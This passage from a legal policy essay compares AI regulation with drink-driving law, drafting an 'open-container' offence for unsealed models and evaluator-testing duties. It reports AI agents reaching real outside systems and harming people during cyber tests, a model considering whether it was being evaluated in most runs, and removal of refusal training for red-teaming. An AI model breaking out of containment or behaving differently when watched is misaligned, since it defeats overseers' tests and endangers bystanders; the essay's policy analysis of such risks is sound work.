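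The definition of "high-risk" is a bigger problem for anyone copying the offence. Italy takes it from the AI Act, which classifies systems mainly by their purpose. Rinaldini points out that an ordinary company that filters job applications with AI could be using a high-risk system. A bad CV filter seems unlikely to put anyone's life in concrete danger, so this example will rarely lead to a conviction. But a general model that can write computer worms might fall outside the offence if nobody has built it into one of the listed uses. Article 437-bis regulates missing safeguards quite well, but it would need a capability test to cover the model that broke out of its evaluation.

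Companies can be liable too. The draft set a fine of between 600 and 1,000 units. Under the general Italian scheme a unit is worth between about €258 and €1,549, so the fine would range from roughly €155,000 to €1.55m. A court can also suspend licences or bar the company from public contracts, but cannot close the business. Studio Cataldi's *Dal rischio algoritmico al reato-presupposto* explains that the company is liable only if its managers or staff commit the offence in its interest or for its benefit. Saving money on safety controls, or skipping them to reach the market sooner, could meet that condition.

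### Limits that companies set for themselves

The leading AI companies have written their own rules, which are closer to the mismatch definition than Italy's offence is. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, as revised in April 2025, has two levels for each kind of dangerous capability. A model with "High" capability needs safeguards before release that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm, and a model with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. In biology, a model reaches High if it can meaningfully help a novice with basic technical training to create a known biological or chemical threat.

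The 2025 versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* also tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. Capability thresholds have a great advantage over proxies such as model size because they describe what people are worried about. The danger is obvious, for example, if a model can guide a novice through making a weapon.

It is much harder to tell whether a model has crossed the line. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied its stricter safeguards for biological and other weapons because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them, though it had not determined that it did. OpenAI took a similar approach to biology that July with ChatGPT agent, saying that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached its High capability threshold. Both companies acted sensibly, like a driver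 who takes a taxi because he has lost count of his drinks. But if either had released its model without the safeguards, a prosecutor could not have won a conviction, because he would have had to prove that the model was over the limit.

Company thresholds resemble THC measurements in that the danger is real, but nobody can tell from the measurement precisely how great it is. The safeguard half has the same difficulty, since the company itself judges whether its safeguards "sufficiently minimise" the danger.

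The companies can also change the thresholds. OpenAI's framework allows it to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that it announces the change and judges that this doesn't meaningfully add to the overall risk. Drivers cannot raise their own legal alcohol limit in response to how others drive. Anthropic published four versions of its policy between September 2023 and May 2025, so a statute that referred to a company's policy could soon refer to different rules. The same problem arose in pathogen law when regulators reorganised the list that included ricin.

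California has made these private limits partly enforceable. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework that includes their own thresholds for catastrophic risk, and to comply with it. A company that breaks its framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1m for each violation. The penalty encourages companies to keep their commitments, but also to commit to less in the first place. If every driver had to publish a personal alcohol limit and pay a fine for exceeding it, the most careful drivers would publish the lowest limits and so run the greatest risk of a fine.

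A legislature could improve on this by setting the capability levels itself and letting the companies propose how to meet the required failure rate. The existing frameworks would be a useful first draft, since the companies have already said they can work with them.

### Training compute as a limit

Other laws set thresholds based on the amount of computing used in training. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has the most dangerous capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, so the threshold works like Indiana's old 0.15% rule. California's Act applies to developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, and its heaviest duties apply only to those that also have revenue above $500m.

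Compute is as easy to measure as alcohol, and perhaps easier. A developer plans a training run months ahead and pays for every hour, so it knows well in advance that it is approaching the threshold. The AI Act relies on this by requiring developers to notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that they will.

But the link between compute and danger keeps changing. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, studied more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, after *m* months a model that once needed 10²⁶ operations needs only:

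*10²⁶ ÷ 2^(m/8)*

After two years this is about 1.3 × 10²⁵, and after five years it is about 5.5 × 10²³. Renting enough H100 chips for 10²⁶ operations would cost about $56m, assuming each chip costs $2 an hour and performs 10¹⁵ operations a second. Five years later an equally capable model would cost about $300,000, even if chips were no cheaper, and its developer would be far below the limit. A fixed limit on operations would therefore allow more capable models over time, just as a limit on pints would allow more alcohol if beer doubled in strength every eight months.

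The legislature could schedule automatic reductions in the compute threshold, but it would not know how fast to make them. "Algorithmic progress in language models" estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved every five to 14 months. Over five years, the compute needed could therefore fall by a factor of 20 to 4,000. A schedule based on the wrong end of that range would either lower the threshold too slowly and miss dangerous models, or lower it too fast and cover student projects.

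Training compute also leaves out much of what makes a model capable. Developers can let a model think for longer when it answers, give it better tools, or train a small model on a large one's answers. DeepSeek-R1 is below both the European and the Californian compute thresholds. For these reasons, Sara Hooker (2024) argues in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain for fixed thresholds to work well.

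Training compute is easy to measure, like blood alcohol, but it is an unreliable indicator of danger, like THC levels. A compute limit also doesn't account for safeguards. It would treat two companies the same if they trained identical models with 10²⁶ operations, even if one guarded its model carefully and the other gave its model an open internet connection and no monitoring.

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) defend a more modest use of compute, as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look. They would then base the requirements on what those models can do. American traffic law uses weight in much the same way. A lorry of 26,001 pounds or more generally counts as a commercial vehicle, which brings its driver under the 0.04% limit, but the police still have to test the driver.

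## Drafting the open-container rule

An impaired-operation offence for AI depends on a failure rate that is difficult to measure. The open-container rule avoids this problem, because an officer only has to find an opened bottle in the wrong part of a car. The rule has the same advantage for cannabis, since an opened packet is much easier to recognise than an impaired driver. States that have legalised cannabis are already copying the rule by requiring cannabis in a vehicle to be secured, unopened and out of everyone's reach (Responsibility.org, *Open Container Laws*, 2025).

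### The federal standard

Congress used highway money to spread the rule, as it did with the drinking age. Section 154 of title 23 of the U.S. Code, which PolicyRisk's *Open Container Requirements* reproduces in full, describes the law that each state should have. *Open Container Laws* (1998), by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) and the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA), turns it into six requirements and explains which existing state laws would fail them.

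| Element | What a state law must cover | Laws that fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Possessing an open container as well as drinking | 16 states banned only drinking |
| Part of the car | The seats and anywhere within easy reach of them | One state allowed a bottle in a closed but unlocked glove compartment |
| Drinks | Beer and wine with at least 0.5% alcohol, and all spirits | Any law that left out weak (3.2%) beer |
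| People | The driver and every passenger | One state covered only drivers |
| Roads | Public highways and their verges, even if the car is parked | 11 states covered only cars in operation |
| Police power | Enforcement without evidence of another offence | One state required the driver to be above a set blood alcohol level |

A container is open if it holds any alcohol and somebody has opened it, broken its seal or removed some of its contents. Many states let restaurant customers take home a resealed bottle of wine, but NHTSA and FHWA's *Regulatory Update of Transfer and Sanction Programs* (2016) confirmed that such a bottle still counts as open and cannot be carried in the passenger area. Tamper-evident packaging does not exempt the bottle. It may show an officer whether anyone has been drinking, but the agencies regard the rule's purpose as keeping alcohol away from the people in the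 car, and the packaging does not do that.

Drivers can put an open bottle in the boot or in a locked container, such as the glove compartment. If the car has no boot, a state may let them put it behind the last upright seat or somewhere people do not normally sit. States may also let passengers drink in taxis, buses, limousines and the living quarters of motor homes, but the driver may never drink.

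A well-drafted rule settles borderline cases in advance. The national parks' rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations (1987), treats a glove compartment as within reach, which avoids disputes over whether a particular driver could reach it. It also exempts vehicles parked at an authorised campsite where the occupants are camping. According to the North Carolina Department of Public Safety's *Open Container*, the state's passenger area includes anything within reach of a seated occupant, but not the space behind the last upright seat of a hatchback.

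The Federal Highway Administration's *Apportionment of Federal-Aid Highway Program Funds for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) lists twelve states that did not comply with the federal open-container requirements: Alaska, Connecticut, Delaware, Hawaii, Louisiana, Maine, Mississippi, Missouri, Ohio, Tennessee, Virginia and Wyoming. The other 38 states and the District of Columbia complied. NHTSA gave the same total for October 2022, so the remaining states do not seem to be moving quickly to comply.

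The penalty gives states little reason to comply. The federal government sets aside 2.5% of a state's money from two large highway programmes, but the state can still spend it on road safety projects or measures against impaired driving. Ohio had about $38m set aside for 2026, out of a total of $1.9bn. By contrast, a state that lowers its drinking age loses money, which is probably part of the reason none does.

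### Why ban the setting

A drink within reach of the driver makes drunk driving easy to commit and hard to catch. Suppose an officer stops an 80 kg man who has half a bottle of wine beside him and a blood alcohol level of 0.03%, well under the limit. The wine contains about 38 grams of alcohol, which by Widmark's formula would raise his level by about 0.07 percentage points. If he drank it soon after the officer let him go, he could be miles away an hour later with a level of about 0.085%.

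The federal standard covers possession by everyone in the car, so an officer can act on an open container no matter who is holding it. A ban only on drinking at the wheel would not help much, because the officer would have to catch the driver drinking. If the ban covered possession by drivers alone, the driver could hand the bottle to a passenger until the officer had gone.

AAA's *Alcohol Open Container*, a June 2026 briefing from the American motoring organisation, describes the rule as a way to deter people from drinking while they drive and to give police a clear basis for intervening at the roadside. The second aim depends on police using the power, but in a survey AAA cites, fewer than half of police agencies reported enforcing their open-container laws.

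### Punishing a stand-in for the wrong

A woman who drives home sober with a half-finished bottle on the passenger seat does nothing dangerous. The state punishes her because other drivers with open bottles drink from them. Legal scholars call this kind of offence a proxy crime. *Proxy Crimes* (Bystranowski and Mungan, 2022) defines it as conduct that is not wrongful in itself but that the state punishes to reduce harm from something else. Its standard example is possessing burglary tools.

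They do not count drink-driving as a proxy crime, because driving above the limit is dangerous on average even if nobody does anything else wrong. An open bottle in a car is more like burglary tools, since it is harmless until somebody drinks from it.

Jeremy Bentham was already complaining about "presumed offences" in English law, such as removing the marks from shipwrecked goods, which Parliament punished because it suggested theft. The legal philosopher Michael Moore thinks such offences face a dilemma. If the innocent act proves the real crime, prosecutors can charge that crime and do not need the proxy offence. If it does not, the proxy offence lets them avoid proving guilt beyond reasonable doubt. He also opposes using such offences to let police step in early, which he says "gives liberty a strong kick in the teeth right at the start".

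Larry Alexander and Kimberly Ferzan, two other criminal law theorists, are blunter: "We reject proxy crimes" (quoted in Lee 2022, *Proxy Crimes and Overcriminalization*). Some people defend these offences by arguing that a general ban on culpable risk-taking would be too vague. Alexander and Ferzan (2018) reply in *Is There a Case for Proxy Crimes?* that vagueness has other remedies. Lee thinks their rejection is incomplete, because it leaves open when the state may demand that citizens obey a rule for the common good, and when disobedience deserves punishment.

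The best defence of the open-container rule is that it is very easy to obey. Bystranowski and Mungan make a similar point about people who carry large sums of cash across the US border. Criminals do this to launder money, and plenty of honest travellers do it too, but an honest traveller only has to fill in a form. In a slightly simplified version of their model, a proxy crime is worthwhile if:

*g × [H₀ − (1 − p) × H₁] > (1 − g) × B + C*

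Here *g* is the proportion of people who would use the conduct to commit the real offence. *H₀* is the average harm they would do without the ban, and *H₁* is the harm they would attempt with it. The police stop a proportion *p* of those attempts. *B* is the burden the ban places on the average innocent person, and *C* is the cost of enforcement and punishment per person.

Suppose that one in five drivers with an open bottle would drink from it, each causing an average of $100 in expected harm. The ban reduces this to $60, and the police prevent a tenth of what remains, leaving $54. The ban therefore prevents $46 of harm per driver who would drink, or $9.20 averaged over all drivers with an open bottle. If having to put the bottle in the boot costs each innocent driver $1 in inconvenience, that averages $0.80 per driver. Adding $3 per driver for enforcement brings the total cost to $3.80,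 which is less than the gain, so the ban is worthwhile.

Without the boot exception, innocent drivers would have to pour away $15 of wine. Their losses alone would come to $12 per driver, and the ban would do more harm than good. These figures are invented, but they show why the exception matters so much. Innocent people lose almost nothing by putting an open bottle in the boot, where it is no use to somebody who wants to drink at the wheel.

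Light penalties also help. In Texas, the maximum penalty for an open container is a $500 fine, whereas a first drink-driving conviction can mean 180 days in jail. Doron Teichman, another legal scholar whom Bystranowski and Mungan discuss, sees lower penalties for proxy crimes as a way to match the punishment to the strength of the evidence. This somewhat concedes Moore's point, because it treats the fine as a reduced punishment for a drink-driving offence that nobody proved. It is better to see the fine as a penalty for ignoring an easy and useful precaution.

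Lee (2021), in *Mala Prohibita and Proportionality*, asks what punishment could be proportionate for conduct that is neither harmful nor wrongful, and notes that a likely answer is none. This is a good reason for drafters not to make an open-container offence punishable by prison.

### A banned combination for AI

The AI equivalent of an open bottle is a dangerous model without its safeguards, and the equivalent of the passenger area is anywhere that the model could act on the outside world. No legislature seems to have enacted such a rule. A draft might begin:

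> 1. A person commits an offence if he keeps a model that he knows is unsealed in a place where it can reach an outside connection.

The word "keeps" covers a model that nobody is running. The offence applies to companies and individuals, and an inspector could enforce it without suspecting them of any other offence.

> 2. A model is unsealed if it has a capability listed in the schedule and lacks a safeguard that the schedule requires for that capability. A safeguard that the user can switch off in the settings does not count.

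The required safeguards would be filters, monitoring and training to refuse dangerous requests. Isolation is left out because clause 3 deals with it. This clause uses the word "lacks" because a newly trained model has no safeguards until its developer adds them, whereas a bottle of wine leaves the winery sealed. A rule that covered only the removal of safeguards would miss such a model.

The second sentence deals with the recorked bottle. If someone strips out a model's refusal training and adds a filter that can be switched off, the model is still unsealed. But a downloaded model with its original safeguards would count as sealed, even though its owner could strip them out in an afternoon. Alcohol law has the same gap, since a driver can open a new bottle in seconds. If a model is too dangerous for people to have even with its original safeguards, the legislature needs a possession offence.

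> 3. An outside connection is within reach if the model, once running, could use it to send data to the internet or instructions to listed laboratory equipment, unless a person must first open the connection.

The listed equipment would include machines that make DNA and robots that handle biological samples. The rule would apply if the model could use the connection, even if it has never tried. A firewall that the model could reconfigure is like an unlocked glove compartment, and a password stored on the same computer is like a key left in the lock. A lock on an AI model has to be stronger than the lock on a glove compartment, which only has to discourage a driver who may well have the key, because the model may be good at breaking into computers.

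Clause 3 does not cover a scientist who reads a model's instructions and types them into a machine himself. If it did, every model with a human reader would count as having an outside connection. That case belongs under the impaired-operation offence.

> 4. A person does not commit the offence if the model is in sealed storage, meaning that nobody can run it without a key kept on a separate system.

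A company could keep encrypted weights on an ordinary server if the key was stored elsewhere, just as many open-container laws let a driver carry an open bottle in the boot. Activity logs would not be enough because, like tamper-evident packaging, they help an inspector find out what happened but do not prevent it.

> 5. A regulator may permit named people to keep an unsealed model with an outside connection, at a stated place and for a stated period, if a supervisor who does not rely on that model can cut the connection at any time.

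The research permit follows the exception for hired vehicles. Passengers in a limousine may drink because the driver is sober. The supervisor has the driver's role, so a company could not give the job to another copy of the unsealed model.

> 6. A person has a defence if he proves that he took reasonable steps to prevent the connection and closed it promptly after learning of it. The maximum penalty is a fine. A court may not punish the same conduct under both this section and the impaired-operation offence.

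Bystranowski and Mungan recommend a defence of this general kind for proxy crimes, because the defendant often has much better access to the evidence than the prosecutor. A company, for example, knows how it configured its network and when it discovered the mistake. They suggest a lower standard of proof than beyond reasonable doubt, so that innocent people have a realistic chance of using the defence. In the United States, it would also be safer to write this as a separate defence than to make the defendant disprove part of the offence. In *Patterson v. New York* (1977), the Supreme Court allowed a state to make murder defendants prove extreme emotional disturbance because it was a separate defence.

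### What the impaired-operation offence would miss

An engineer who copies an unsealed model to a server with an open internet connection on Friday, ready for work on Monday, commits the open-container offence even if nobody runs the model over the weekend. An intruder, or a program scheduled by mistake, could start it immediately. She does not commit the impaired-operation offence, because storing a model is not operating it.

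A developer can also commit the impaired-operation offence without breaking the open-container rule. This happens if a model has every required safeguard, a stranger publishes a prompt that defeats them all, and the developer knowingly leaves the model running. The developer is like a man who drinks in a bar and drives home without a bottle in the car.

| Situation | Open-container offence | Impaired-operation offence |
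|---|---|---|
| Unsealed model, connected but not running | Yes | No |
| Unsealed model, running on a properly isolated computer | No | No, if isolation keeps failures within the limit |
| Model with all required safeguards, running although they fail too often | No | Yes |
| Unsealed model, running with an open internet connection | Yes | Yes, if failures exceed the limit |

The model does not have to misbehave in any of these cases. To prove the open-container offence, the prosecution has to show that the model was on the list, that a safeguard was missing, that the defendant knew this, and that there was a usable connection. It can establish most of this by examining how somebody set up a computer, which is much easier than predicting what a model will do, and it does not need to estimate a failure rate.

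The proxy crime objection, like Ashworth's objection to possession offences, is weaker when an AI agent could cause harm without anyone deciding that it should. When a model is already running, the combination is dangerous in itself, as drunk driving is. The objection is stronger in the engineer's case, because that model would do nothing until somebody started it.

### A permitted red-team exercise

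A red team is a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses. Suppose a developer hires one to find out whether its new model could break into a hospital's computer network. The team removes the model's refusal training, so that refusals don't hide what it can do, and gives it a replica of such a network to attack.

If the replica has no route to the internet, the team needs no permit. The team would need one under clause 5 if the model had to download software during the test, or if the team wanted to see how the model searches for information about its target. The regulator could then require all traffic to go through a relay that allows only approved downloads, with a supervisor ready to disconnect it.

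Suppose the relay has a flaw and the model reaches a real hospital, as agents reached real systems in the tests that developers disclosed in 2026. The permit covered only the approved connection, so the developer would have to rely on the defence in clause 6. The defence should succeed if a competent engineer had checked the relay and the supervisor cut the connection within minutes, but fail if the supervisor was asleep.

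The permit could easily do more harm than good if it took three months to get. Developers would test their models with the safeguards on, or with less realistic tools, and learn less about the danger. A regulator could avoid this by approving a site and its supervisors for a year at a time and letting them run as many tests as they like.

### A hobbyist's computer

A student downloads a model, removes its refusal training with a free program and runs it on his gaming computer. Like nearly all computers, his is connected to a network, in this case his home Wi-Fi. Whether he has committed an offence depends on the schedule.

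If the model has no listed capability, a user can remove any safeguards he likes. But if the schedule included Level 1 from the impaired-operation offence, which covers help with planning an ordinary robbery, many general models would probably qualify. The rule would then make offenders of a great many people who wanted a chatbot that swears or writes violent fiction.

Complying would also be harder for them than for a driver, who can put an open container in the boot. Suppose one in 10,000 of these hobbyists would use the model for a crime that causes $20,000 of harm. Even a ban that prevented every such crime would save only $2 per hobbyist. If keeping the model offline cost each of them $50 in lost usefulness, the ban would cost far more than it saved. At Level 2, where the crime might be a $10m attack on a hospital, a ban that prevented a tenth of the attacks would save $100 per hobbyist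 at the same rate of misuse. The schedule for this offence should therefore begin at Level 2.

A hobbyist with a Level 2 model could comply by running it inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer within his real one, with network access turned off. Setting this up takes a few minutes for somebody who already knows how to modify a model. A Level 3 model might be able to escape from the virtual machine, so the schedule should require a physically separate computer. If a regulator adds a model to the list, people who have already downloaded it should get the same 60 days to comply as under the possession offence.

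Even with these limits, the rule would catch too many security firms. Some use models without refusal training to attack their clients' systems, with permission, and report the weaknesses before criminals find them. They need a dangerous capability, no refusals and an internet connection, which is the combination the offence forbids.

Courts have faced this problem with burglary tools. In *Benton v. United States* (1956), which Bystranowski and Mungan describe, police searched the boot of a man's car and found a sledgehammer, an axe, two wrecking bars, a hacksaw and a knotted rope. He was convicted under a law that covered any tool that might reasonably be used in any crime, unless the owner could give a satisfactory explanation. A federal appeals court reversed the conviction because such tools have too many honest uses to infer a criminal purpose from possession alone.

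Security firms would need standing permits that cover their normal work at any client's site, with a supervisor for each job. A large firm could manage this, but a freelance researcher who works alone would have to hire a supervisor or stop using unsealed models online. If he stopped, some of the weaknesses he would have found would remain for criminals to exploit. A legislature could let him share a supervisor with other researchers through a professional body, but complying would still be much harder for him than putting an open bottle in the boot is for a driver.

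## Testing for the offence and proving it

Under the open-container rule, an inspector only has to check how somebody set up a computer, but he has to get into the building first. Proving the impaired-operation offence also requires a test result. Drink-driving laws have been used to obtain test results from unwilling people for more than seventy years.

### From the traffic stop to the breath test

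An American police officer generally needs reasonable suspicion of an offence to stop a car, but the offence can be as minor as a broken tail light. If he then smells alcohol, he usually asks the driver to walk along a line and blow into a hand-held device. Poor results on these tests give him grounds for an arrest, and a more accurate machine at the police station gives the reading used at trial. Sober drivers are let go at each step, so most of the people who reach that machine have been drinking.

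At a checkpoint, police stop drivers without suspecting them of anything. In *Michigan Department of State Police v. Sitz* (1990), the Supreme Court voted six to three to uphold a checkpoint where officers had stopped 126 cars in 75 minutes, for about 25 seconds each, and arrested two drunk drivers. The stops were brief, and officers stopped every car instead of choosing whom to stop.

Courts have limited this permission. Michigan's Supreme Court later banned the checkpoints under the state constitution. In *City of Indianapolis v. Edmond* (2000), the US Supreme Court struck down similar checkpoints for drugs because their main purpose was ordinary crime control rather than road safety. A regulator that inspected every AI developer on a fixed schedule to check safeguards would have a better chance in court than one that made unannounced visits to look for crimes.

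### Refusing the test

A breath test works only if the driver blows into the device. New York dealt with this in 1953 by passing the first implied consent law, and every state now has one. These laws treat anyone who drives on a public road as having agreed to a chemical test if the police lawfully arrest him for drink-driving. He can still refuse, but he usually loses his licence for months or longer, even if no court convicts him. The prosecutor can also tell the jury that he refused.

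A very drunk driver may think it better to refuse a test than to take it and fail. In 2011, more than a fifth of the American drivers whom police asked to take a test refused, and some states have made refusal a crime.

*Birchfield v. North Dakota* (2016) limited laws that make it a crime to refuse a test. Danny Birchfield drove into a ditch, and a roadside breath test put him at over three times the legal limit. He refused a blood test, and North Dakota convicted him for refusing. The Supreme Court reversed his conviction but allowed Minnesota to prosecute a man who had refused a breath test.

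The Court reasoned that a breath test needs no needle and measures only alcohol, whereas the police can keep a blood sample and learn much more from it. The police can therefore require a breath test without a warrant after a lawful arrest, and a state can make refusal a crime. They need a warrant for a blood test unless there is an emergency. If there is neither, a state can take away a driver's licence for refusing the test but cannot prosecute the driver for refusing.

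In Britain, a driver who fails to provide a specimen without a reasonable excuse faces up to six months in prison, the same maximum as a driver who is over the limit, so he gains very little by refusing.

### Interlocks and built-in detection

Courts can also order a convicted drunk driver to fit an ignition interlock, a breath tester wired to the car's starter. The engine won't start if he has been drinking, and the device requires further tests during the journey so that a sober friend can't just start the car for him. Elder and colleagues (2011) reviewed the research and found that interlocks typically cut rearrests by about two-thirds while they were fitted, but the benefit disappeared once drivers had them removed.

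In 2021 Congress ordered NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, to require every new car to have technology that detects impairment without any action by the driver and then prevents or limits driving. The technology may measure blood alcohol, infer impairment from how the person drives, or do both. Prosecutors can likewise use either kind of evidence to prove drunk driving.

The rule was due by 15 November 2024, but NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), a February report to Congress, gives no date for it. No car in production can passively detect a blood alcohol level of 0.08%. Hoodline (2026) reports that the House of Representatives voted 268 to 164 in January against cutting off money for the rule, and CBT News reported in the spring that a separate bill to repeal the mandate was still in committee.

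NHTSA's main worry is false alarms. Americans make about 227 billion car journeys a year, and the agency estimates that even 99.9% accuracy could mean millions to tens of millions of errors. This looks too low, because 0.1% of 227 billion is 227 million. A system that was right 99.9% of the time about both drunk and sober drivers would stop nearly all of the roughly 127 million drunk journeys a year, but also about 227 million sober ones, so almost two-thirds of the drivers it stopped would be sober.

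Interlocks avoid most of this problem because courts order them for people who have already driven drunk. Those people are much more likely than the average driver to drive drunk, so a larger share of the alarms are genuine.

### How evaluators get in now

AI evaluators mostly get access because the developer agrees. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before release under an unpaid agreement, using remote access and some information from the company. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text.

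Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked under similar terms when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. This reflects well on Anthropic, but a court could not count on every company to do the same, especially one facing prosecution.

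Developers can also decline to submit a model for testing before release. In September 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) describes this as the first time the company had bypassed the institute. Weeks earlier, AISI had linked 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions in its cyber tests to the previous model, Mythos 5, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026).

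Anthropic may have had a good reason. It had limited Mythos 5.1 to selected US organisations and was working with the US government to widen access. But the system was voluntary, so Anthropic did not need a reason. Within a few months, AISI was testing a pre-release version of the next model, Mythos 5.2.

The American system is also voluntary, at least on paper. An executive order of 2 June 2026 directed agencies to design a framework under which developers may give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. The decision depends on how capable a model is at hacking and related tasks.

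Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes the order as disclaiming any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" requirement. Just Security argues that the president could not have imposed one unless an existing statute authorized it or Congress passed a new one.

A developer that refuses therefore breaks no rule in the order, but it may worry about what the government will do next. The same month, the government banned foreigners from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Brennan Center (2026) thought the ban might preview how the government would regulate AI. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only".

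It is hard to tell who is right, because the government finalised the framework in August and never published it. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that in November the government declined to produce key documents for a non-profit that had sued to get them. Unlike a driver who is asked to take a breath test, an AI developer therefore can't look up what it would lose by refusing.

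Britain has taken a firmer approach to child abuse images. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 gives border officers the power to make a traveller unlock a phone or laptop for inspection if they reasonably suspect that he poses a sexual risk to children. The power resembles a breath test after a traffic stop, because the officer must first have a suspicion and refusing is an offence.

| Power | What allows the test | Consequence of refusing |
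|---|---|---|
| US breath test | A lawful arrest for drink-driving | Loss of licence, and prosecution in some states |
| UK border inspection | Reasonable suspicion about the traveller | Prosecution |
| US AI framework, June 2026 | The developer's agreement | None stated in the order |

### A duty to be tested

An AI statute could copy implied consent by making evaluation a condition of running a powerful model. It might say:

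> Anyone who operates a model trained with more than the scheduled amount of computing must let an authorised evaluator test it before first running it, once a year after that, and within two days of a serious incident. The operator must keep a copy of each version it runs, the safeguard settings, and complete logs of the model's actions as an agent for at least two years. An operator that refuses a test must stop running the model until the test takes place. Refusal without a reasonable excuse is also an offence, with the same maximum penalty as impaired operation. An operator whose model fails may have a different evaluator test the same stored version again.

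The first clause uses training compute only to decide who must give evaluators access, so it matters less that compute is a poor measure of danger. "First running it" includes running it inside the company, as in the impaired-operation offence. Evaluators would need the model with its safeguards, to see how often the safeguards fail, and without them, to see what the model can do. The operator should supply the computing power. By July 2026, rising compute costs were already putting pressure on the people who test frontier models, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026).

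*Birchfield* suggests a limit on what an evaluator may demand without a warrant. Running a fixed set of tasks and recording the scores is fairly similar to a breath test. Copying the weights or reading customers' conversations is more like taking blood, because the state would get far more information than it was testing for. I would require a warrant for either of these.

Alcohol law also has a precedent for inspecting businesses. In *Colonnade Catering Corp. v. United States* (1970), a caterer with a liquor licence refused to unlock his storeroom, so federal inspectors broke the lock. The Supreme Court accepted that Congress could order inspections of the liquor trade. But it held that the inspectors could not force their way in, because Congress had chosen to punish refusal with a $500 fine instead.

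In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the US Supreme Court listed liquor sales as one of only four industries that it had treated as closely regulated enough for inspections without a warrant. The others were gun dealing, mining and junkyards. AI is not on the list, so an American statute should let an AI operator ask a judge to review an inspection demand before any penalty for refusing applies.

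Clause 2 would help investigators find incidents that nobody noticed at the time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes such a search. The company first scanned about 141,000 records of model runs and found three incidents in which its models had got into real outside systems. That scan missed a set of runs that also had internet access, and in August the company found a fourth incident among them, from January. It then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. Without stored records, the January incident would probably have stayed hidden.

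Ideally, the logs would also record which runs had an outside connection, and the model could not edit the logs. Under US law, companies cannot invoke the privilege against self-incrimination, so prosecutors could use the logs against the company operating the model. Its employees could still refuse to testify against themselves.

Evaluators need to keep records too. In *State v. Cassidy* (2018), New Jersey's Supreme Court ruled more than 20,000 breath test results inadmissible because a police sergeant had skipped a step when he calibrated the machines. In *Bullcoming v. New Mexico* (2011), prosecutors in a drunk-driving case called a colleague of the analyst who had tested the defendant's blood, and the US Supreme Court held that the defendant had the right to question the analyst himself. An AI evaluator would therefore have to log every prompt, tool and score, and expect to explain them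 in court.

In clause 3, the order to stop matters more than the fine. If a model earns $30m a day, an hour's revenue would cover a $1m fine for refusal. The order to stop running the model is the equivalent of losing a driving licence, and it costs the company more every day it holds out. Refusal still needs the same maximum penalty as impaired operation, or a guilty operator that was about to retire the model anyway would refuse.

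The second test in clause 4 also comes from drink-driving law. New York lets a driver have his own doctor carry out an additional test, and British police take two breath samples and use the lower reading. A delayed second test works better for AI, because a stored model stays the same, whereas a driver sobers up while he waits. The operator would also have to preserve the filters and monitoring, since it could otherwise fix them before the second test and pass.

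Unlike a breath test, an AI evaluation can hurt bystanders. AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after agents acted against real people during its tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says the institute resumed most of its work around the start of October, with tighter internet controls and real-time monitoring. Evaluators should therefore need the same permit as a developer's own red team before connecting an unsealed model to the internet.

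### Models that recognise the test

The main difference between breath tests and AI evaluations is that an AI model that recognises an evaluation may be able to change the behaviour the evaluator is trying to measure. A drunk driver who sees a police officer can stand up straight and speak carefully, but he cannot lower his blood alcohol level.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports signs of this from pre-release tests of models. In one of these tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, according to the Chinese news site ifeng.

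This figure is very high, but it comes from one pre-release test of one model. It counts every run in which Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that it was being tested, whether or not it was convinced, and it does not show that the model behaved any differently as a result. The figure also needs to be compared with the rate in ordinary use. If the model considers the possibility just as often when a customer asks it to fix a spreadsheet, it cannot tell tests from ordinary use, and any extra care it takes when it suspects a test would carry over to ordinary use.

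There is separate evidence that models can distinguish tests from real use. In *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of Llama-3.3-70B, an older model with downloadable weights. The classifiers could separate test prompts from prompts typical of real use, so the model represented the distinction internally. This does not establish that the model acted on it.

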